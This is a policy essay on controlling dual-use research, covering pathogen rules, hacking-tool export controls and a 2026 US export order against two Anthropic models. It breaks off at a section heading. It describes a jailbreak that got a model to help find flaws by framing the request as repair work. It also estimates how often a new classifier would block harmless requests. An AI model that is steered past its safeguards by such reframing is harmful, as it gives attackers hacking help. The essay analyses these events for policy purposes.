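Laboratory methods and computer code are harder to control than satellites or milling machines, which an inspector can stop at a port. Everyone who receives a method or a program has a copy, so a government cannot take it back after it has been published. Defenders also need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A vaccine developer has to understand how a virus spreads, and a company protecting its network has to understand how intruders get in.

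Governments have therefore usually tried to control things linked to the knowledge, such as microbes, research funding or sales of finished software, rather than the knowledge itself. The American rules on who may hold dangerous microbes, which Congress tightened after the anthrax letters of 2001, are still in force. The United States has been less consistent on risky pathogen research, issuing five policies since 2012, and it took eight years to turn an international agreement on hacking tools into a domestic rule.

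### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, and five died.

Congress had begun to regulate such microbes a few years earlier, after a near miss. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection by pretending to run a laboratory. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, writes that no law stopped private citizens from owning plague, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the resulting controls.

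Congress put that remedy into the 1996 anti-terrorism law, the same law that, for fertilizer, only ordered studies. The law required the CDC to list the most dangerous microbes and toxins, called "select agents", and the CDC took the first 42 from the Australia Group's export list. From April 1997, a laboratory had to register before it shipped or received a select agent, but one that just kept the anthrax it already had did not have to tell anyone.

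This gap hampered the investigation in 2001. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. The CDC could name only those that had sent or received anthrax since 1997.

Two laws closed the gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 26, 2001 set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. Restricted persons include people convicted of or charged with a serious crime, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 then required everyone who possesses a select agent to register, even if it never leaves the building.

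A university that wants to study anthrax now has to register the laboratory, write a security plan and accept inspections. Each researcher who needs access sends fingerprints and other details to the FBI, which checks them against its records. The laboratory needs approval before sending a sample to another registered laboratory, and it must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. Its staff made 196 inspections that year. FBI checks identified 18 restricted persons, compared with 4,210 approvals, and the most common reason for restriction was being in the country illegally. The agencies must review the list of select agents and toxins at least every two years. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's *Biennial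 Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) made the latest changes to the agricultural part of the list that December.

Officials apply the rules, but it is hard to tell whether they prevent attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. In the one confirmed loss, the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. Nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. The United States has not had another deadly anthrax attack, but such attacks were extremely rare before 2001 too. Germany, which had only hoaxes in 2001, passed no new biosecurity law and kept relying on laboratory safety rules, the oldest of which dates from 1900. It has not had a deadly attack either.

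The list also leaves other ways to get a pathogen. Many select agents live in soil or animals, where a trained microbiologist could find them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal study, explains that the rules cover synthetic genetic material if it can produce an infectious virus. They apply only to whole genomes, so they leave out shorter sequences that could also be dangerous. The rules work best for agents that no longer exist in nature, such as smallpox, because a thief would have very few places to get them.

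### The suspect inside the laboratory

The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who developed anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had worked for two decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores had come from, so some doubt remains.

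If the FBI was right, the laws of 2001 and 2002 did little to guard against the kind of attack that had caused the deaths. Ivins needed anthrax for his job, and nothing publicly known about him in 2001 would have made him a restricted person. He kept working at the laboratory for years after the FBI began vetting its staff. A complete register would have helped investigators find the laboratories with the Ames strain sooner, but it would probably not have stopped the letters.

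Congress passed both laws years before the FBI settled on Ivins. In the weeks after September 11, people mostly feared foreign terrorists, and lawmakers also remembered Harris. Vetting and registration suited both fears. The first explanation of the event shaped the remedy, as it did with the Hugging Face intrusion.

Rules aimed at insiders came later. The Army acted first, setting up its own stricter program because of findings from the anthrax investigation. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to identify the select agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or other severe damage, and they chose 13. Since 2012, laboratories with these "Tier 1" agents have had to assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterward. They must also train staff every year to recognize suspicious behavior, and put three physical barriers between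 an intruder and the agent. These measures are better suited to a case like Ivins's than a records check is, but they depend on colleagues noticing a problem and reporting it.

The response to the letters may also have increased the number of possible insiders. Congress greatly expanded biodefense funding after 2001, and by the end of 2012 more than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents. Nobody knows how many had access before, because most laboratories did not have to register. The number of people with approval has since fallen by about a third.

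### What the rules cost researchers

Many scientists expected the new laws to damage the research that protects people from these diseases. Some well-known researchers announced they would give up select agents rather than comply, and some laboratories reportedly destroyed their collections.

Dias and colleagues tested this fear in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, for comparison. Researchers published more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year after 2002 than before, and more institutions took part. New authors also joined the field, though many soon left. But each paper cost much more, according to figures Morse gives from the study.

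| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The evidence against the two laws is weaker than The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, suggests. The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, for reasons unrelated to the rules. If the same reasons affected the other two organisms, the increase left to explain is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Both came under the same regulations, so the rules alone can't easily explain why the cost rose so much more for anthrax. One likely cause is the sudden surge in anthrax funding, because a field usually takes years to produce results from a large increase in funding. Morse adds that researchers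 may have moved to costlier work, such as tests on monkeys in high-security laboratories.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. These effects matter for security as well as science, because restrictions meant to stop biological attacks can also affect treatment development and outbreak monitoring (Berger, 2018, *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis*). Even so, 93% of researchers in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents. They rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules, although that check would probably have cleared Ivins.

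### A license to publish a paper

The select agent rules protect samples but do not restrict what a researcher may write about an experiment. This became a problem in September 2011. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which best stand in for humans in flu research. Natural H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States had done similar work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

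Fouchier wanted to show that the virus might become able to cause a pandemic, and to help health officials recognize dangerous changes early. Critics feared that a terrorist could copy the experiment or that the altered virus could escape. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of the methods. But no system existed for giving those details only to the flu researchers who needed them. The board reviewed revised papers the following March and accepted both, Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

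Some Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, but no Dutch law let them censor scientific work. According to a chronology from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, requiring an export license appeared to be their only option. European rules required a license to export technology related to listed pathogens, and *Science* is an American journal, so submitting the paper counted as an export. This was apparently the first time a European government had demanded a license before a scientist could submit a manuscript to a journal.

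The rules exempted basic research. Fouchier said his work qualified, though at other times he had described it as a step toward preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. At first he refused to apply for a license. Under Dutch law he could have faced up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied under protest. The government approved the application on April 27, 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

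Erasmus sued to establish that scientists did not need such licenses. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. The court relied partly on Resolution 1540, the UN measure that followed the exposure of the Khan network. In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam appeals court annulled that ruling without deciding whether scientists needed the licenses. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to appeal because it had already received its license.

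The outcome left Dutch scientists unsure of the law. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the policy researcher Koos van der Bruggen said most people involved assumed that researchers still needed a license, and that anyone who disagreed would have to go to court before applying. Going to court could delay a paper for years. Neither court settled whether the rule covered a paper in a Dutch journal, which foreigners could read online within minutes, or a talk at a conference. Fouchier had already described his main results in Malta without a license.

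Export law gave the Dutch government a chance to read the paper and probably delayed publication by only a few weeks. But the government applied it after the team had already made the virus and announced the result. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted a standing committee that scientists could consult from the funding stage onward. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

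### Five American policies in fourteen years

The American government could act earlier because it paid for the research. It acted through grant conditions, which officials can change without a vote in Congress.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days so that governments could consider how to respond. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they resumed only a year later. Meanwhile, the government published a policy covering research it funded on 15 microbes and toxins. Agencies had to check this research for seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and manage the risks. A second policy in 2014 required universities to identify such research too.

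Several laboratory accidents came to light in 2014. In June dozens of CDC staff may have come into contact with live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. In July government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC also admitted that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people.

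The funding pause applied to gain-of-function experiments, but none of the accidents that preceded it involved one. They were failures of storage, labeling and sterilization. Critics of Fouchier's work had wanted gain-of-function experiments stopped since 2011, and the accidents gave them an opportunity. They had a fair point, because an altered flu virus could also escape through the same ordinary mistakes.

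In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the funding pause and set up a panel to review proposals that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The new funding rules covered pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal. Klotz and Koblentz describe the rules as the end of six years of debate, though they wanted stronger reviews.

COVID-19 exposed the weakness of that definition. The virus killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, but it infected so many that millions died. Critics concluded that the government needed to oversee more kinds of viruses (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The NIH had also funded research in Wuhan that altered bat coronaviruses, but had not sent the project to the review panel because it judged that the viruses fell outside the definition. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that caused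 the pandemic, but the case suggested that too much depended on one agency's judgment about its own grants.

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier policies into one that covered more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the new policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the government would not tell the public more about the experiments it approved.

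That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. The replacement policy, due within 120 days, took more than 14 months.

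### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars the government from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Its definition uses almost the same seven results as the 2012 policy, but those results can now lead to a ban instead of a review, and the policy covers any biological agent instead of only 15. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system.

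A scientist who wants to study how a flu virus adapts to new hosts must first judge whether the work could produce one of the seven results. If so, the scientist and a university committee compare the risks and benefits before applying for money. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and committee must also write a plan showing that the experiment will not cross into the banned category. A single government-wide board then reviews the project, normally within 90 days. The board can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Researchers and institutions that break the rules could lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

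ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the policy as a single, clear standard. Lipsitch disagreed, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM, the microbiologists' society, says the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease.

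The first projects to stop give some support to the critics. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that about half concerned tuberculosis. The disease kills many people, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. The 40 projects remain on hold until the agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review board. One part of the policy requires the guidance within 120 days, by mid-November 2026, and another within 180 days, by mid-January 2027.

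The policy has gaps as well. It does not bind researchers who work entirely with private money, and binding them would require a new law. It also allows purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern. The White House plans to have a group of agencies monitor how AI affects biology.

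### Why the research policy never settled

The government set the scope of each policy to fit the most recent event. The 2017 rules fitted the H5N1 papers, but then a less deadly virus caused a pandemic. The government has now avoided this problem by dropping lists and covering every pathogen, but many more scientists now have to interpret general words such as "significant".

Any such boundary also depends on predicting what an experiment will produce. Fouchier's team was surprised that its virus spread through the air. Requiring researchers to report only work they expect to be dangerous will miss some dangerous work, but requiring them to report everything that could conceivably become dangerous will bring in large amounts of ordinary work. The 2026 policy sets the test at a "non-trivial likelihood", which two competent scientists could easily interpret differently.

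Scientists disagree about whether the research is worth its risk, and experience does little to resolve this. Supporters say it helps officials recognize dangerous viruses and prepare vaccines, but a vaccine draws on many pieces of research, so nobody can say how much one experiment contributed. Opponents say the research carries a small chance of an enormous disaster. Because the chance is small, years without a disaster would be likely even if they were right. Establishing the origin of COVID-19 could have settled part of the argument, but investigators have not done so.

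Each new attempt was easy to make because the policy consisted of grant conditions, which a president can replace by order. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that American policy in this field had evolved as new threats emerged. The select agent rules have changed less, partly because Congress wrote their main requirements into law, and the July 2026 policy did not change them.

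In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing its basic laboratory safety guidelines, which date from the 1970s and focus on genetic engineering, with rules that cover all biological hazards.

### Hacking tools and the people who use them

In March 2011, protesters in Cairo entered offices of Egypt's State Security service and found an offer to sell it FinFisher, spyware from the British and German company Gamma. That August, journalists in Tripoli found a center where Libyan agents had monitored people's emails with equipment from the French company Amesys. Export lists did not control products like these for their use in surveillance, although many already needed a license because they used encryption.

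In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted new controls proposed by Britain and France. One dealt with "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections to take data or run somebody else's instructions. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate these programs, such as the console a police officer uses to direct spyware. They also controlled the technical information needed to develop intrusion software. They left the software itself uncontrolled, since a traveler with an infected phone might otherwise have needed an export license.

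The European Union adopted the change in October 2014, as Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015) notes. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposed rules on May 20, 2015. Under these, companies would have needed a license to send the listed items to any country except Canada. BIS (2015) also wanted exporters to explain in a letter what their products could do.

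Security researchers objected that the draft would also restrict defensive work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes an "exploit", code that uses the flaw to break in. The software's maker needs that information to repair the flaw, but an attacker could use it too. Companies also hire testers to attack their own networks with the same kinds of tools that criminals use. Under the deemed export rule, an American researcher might have needed a license to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office. Licensing takes weeks, but defenders sometimes have to fix a flaw within hours. Security researchers made a similar objection to the 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

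Dartmouth computer scientist Bratus (2015) told the bureau that the wording was vague and too broad, and that the bureau's attempt to clarify it had not helped. Cisco, Google, Symantec and other companies also opposed the draft. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* quotes Cisco's warning of "significant unintended consequences". Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad* reports that legislators and internet freedom groups agreed.

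Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) argued that the controls did not restrict research on exploits or even their sale. It was right that exploits themselves were not on the control list. But the proposed US rules treated unpublished research on how to exploit computers as controlled technology, so security researchers had good reason to worry about sharing their findings.

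The dispute was partly about the American wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, compared the draft with the British version of the same entry and found that the American rules could affect people who report security flaws, while the British rules did not. It also argued that the American draft ignored Wassenaar's general exemptions for public information and basic scientific research.

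The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in late July 2015. Export rules do not require public comment, so the department could have put the rule into force before hearing objections. Security teams would then have had to work under it, or stop sharing information, while they argued against it.

The technical entry was also part of the problem, so American officials returned to Wassenaar with security experts. The members rejected most of their proposals in 2016 but agreed to changes in December 2017. The new text exempted information that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also narrowed the software entry to tools that create, deliver or command intrusion software, leaving out those that only communicate with it.

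The bureau's interim final rule, issued in October 2021 and in effect since March 2022, lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without applying for a license. Companies generally still need a license to sell to governments in countries of concern, including China and Russia, and they may not use the exemption if they know or have reason to know that the buyer will break into computers without permission. This rule fits the original problem, the sale of spyware to abusive governments, much more closely.

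In 2023, German prosecutors used the control against the kind of company that inspired it. They charged four former executives of FinFisher's German business, which had by then collapsed, with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. But a license requirement does not stop a sale that officials want. Israel's defense ministry approved exports of Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists and activists. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, two weeks after issuing its own rule on hacking tools.

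## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. It acted within days of learning that one of them had a weakness, whereas it had taken eight years to turn an international agreement on hacking tools into a workable rule. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide, and the government withdrew the order 18 days later. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone used the weakness to do damage.

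### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on the same kind of model. Officials had fought for weeks over how strict it should be. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

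Agencies also had 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary review framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that the order itself creates no such power. A later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licenses. Many people nevertheless took the first clause as a promise that there would be no licensing.

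### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a *Financial Times* report reprinted in The Irish Times, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier.

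Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to senior officials, on June 11 or 12, depending on the report. According to the *Financial Times*, he was worried about the abilities of advanced models in general, not only Anthropic's. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent decided to block access and that President Trump approved.

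At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Because of the deemed export rule, the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

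The public learned of the jailbreak only because of the order, so the jailbreak was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Public pressure played no part in the decision. A report from one well-connected company was enough to prompt the order because the Commerce Department could issue it without a vote or public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter either, according to S&P Global (2026).

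### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former "AI czar", published the fullest version of the government's case in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

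Kessler put less weight on Amazon's warning. He told the committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, conducts such evaluations. But if the department had approved Fable's launch only days before the release, it is hard to see what besides Amazon's report could have led it to reverse course so quickly.

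Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor flaws that were already known. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's teams had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

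Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many of these models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

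These results undermine the claim that Amazon's researchers had obtained something new. But the tasks were too easy to show whether a more ambitious attacker could have used the same method to uncover flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She concluded that Anthropic could not remove this behavior without making the model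 worse at defending software.

*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports a less favorable description of the same output from people familiar with Amazon's concerns. They said the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", meaning code that shows a flaw is real. Both descriptions can be accurate, since such code is useful to both defenders and attackers. The 2013 controls on intrusion software ran into the same difficulty, and Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate them, thought the government was repeating the mistake.

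Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, counted about 100 signatures from security professionals at companies including Nvidia and Google. The signers argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it, and that the order took tools away from defenders while their adversaries advanced. According to Moussouris, her fellow signers had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but not of what the researchers had found.

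The order may have had another motive. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this with the company. Some later coverage, including *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), said the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak. But the original report concerned access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards to get past.

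If the suspicion was correct, it would help explain the shutdown, but not the form of the order. Anthropic already barred users in China, and a group that got in with a stolen or borrowed account would have ignored a license requirement too. Better account security would have been a more direct remedy.

Politics may also have mattered. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the two were in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection between it and the dispute. The government did not restrict OpenAI's models, although they could perform the tasks in Amazon's report. An official explained that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's ability. That reason is coherent, but it concerns Mythos's full abilities, which Amazon's researchers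 had not gained access to.

### What did Anthropic export?

The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, named the two models but did not make clear why using them over the internet should count as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

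Export law applies most clearly to the models' weights. Sending a copy abroad is an export, and letting a foreign employee work with them directly is probably a deemed export. The government had stopped enforcing its general control on weights in 2025, but an "is informed" letter can impose a license requirement without such a control. Customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them could not have cut off the British hospitals that, according to one member of Parliament, were using Fable. It could have kept foreign engineers away from the weights, perhaps including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

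A legal theory based on the model's outputs would cover customers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Certain hacking tools are on the control list, so detailed instructions for building one might be controlled technology, and sending them to a user in Brazil would be an export. But most of what Fable writes is unrelated to hacking. To ban all access on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not mention individual outputs or specify which controlled items they would help anyone build.

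The letter's wording suggests that the government meant any access, which is the hardest of the three readings to defend. The regulations cover a foreigner's access to controlled technology inside the United States only if there is a "release", and the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access is not one. A Fable user sends a question and reads an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau had long treated such remote use as outside its rules. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act that January, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

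The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. The law review compares distillation to working back from machine-readable object code to something like the source code. Engineers can do this with great effort, yet the deemed export rule still leaves out object code. The comparison is a good argument for foreigners inside the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

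The regulation cited in the letter also fits the order poorly. It covers military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians. The letter also cited a broader provision that lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technology, but this too applies only if there is an export. According to the law review, Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. That is hard to reconcile with the company's stronger argument, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it.

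House members questioned the order's legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The next company to receive such an order will face the same uncertainty about its legal basis.

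### Two standards for restricting a model

Even a government with clear legal power to restrict AI models would have to decide when to use it. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), a government relations strategist, sets out two possible standards. Under an added-risk standard, officials would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do materially more than other available models do. Under a capability standard, they would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models had the same ability.

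The added-risk standard rests on an old argument about foreign availability. If an attacker can get the same help from a Chinese model, restricting the American one hurts American companies and their customers a great deal but barely hinders the attacker. The standard also keeps controls rare, since most new models add little danger.

Supporters of the capability standard can answer that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. By the time officials have proof that a model gives attackers something new, attackers may already have used it. The added-risk standard could also let danger build up gradually. If each developer needs to show only that its model is no more than slightly better than the last one, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any of them triggering a control.

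The irreversibility argument is much stronger for models that people can download than for Fable, which Anthropic switched off within hours. Some consequences would have outlasted the shutdown, such as flaws an attacker had already found or answers a rival had already collected for distillation. But a government can wait longer for evidence when the developer can still withdraw the model.

Hoefer worries that agencies will gradually adopt the capability standard because it is easier to apply. They would only have to test one model, while judging added risk requires knowing what models around the world can currently do. CAISI already tests advanced models before release, but there is no published rule for which results lead to which restrictions.

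The June order does not fit either standard well. GPT-5.5 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so a standard based on that ability should have restricted it too, and the report showed little added risk. The order makes more sense as a judgment about the safeguards. Mythos's full abilities were new, only Fable's safeguards kept them from the public, and Amazon had found a way around those safeguards within three days. Officials could reasonably wonder how many more there were. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this reasoning consistently would stop nearly all new releases. A workable rule would need a threshold for how serious a gap in safeguards must be to justify restrictions.

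### The repaired safeguards

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to an approved list of organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model again. Fable stayed restricted until the government withdrew the rest of the order on June 30, and it came back online the next day. In his earlier letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

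In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is surprising if the old safeguards were weak enough to justify the order.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a small increase could matter because attacks are rare. Suppose programmers send Fable ten million requests a day and 1,000 of these use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of them stops 990 attacks. If it also blocks one extra harmless request in every 200, that adds about 50,000 blocked harmless requests a day, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops.

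The security gain looks small as well. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic's tests showed could find the same flaws. In a July post, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that the flaws remain in the software whether or not a model helps people find them. The classifier would be more useful if somebody could have extended the technique to harder targets, but the published evidence does not show whether anyone could.

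Anthropic's commitments may matter for longer. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. The promises are not legally binding, so future management could drop them, but they give officials a regular way to raise concerns before a release instead of three days after it.

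### A scale for jailbreaks

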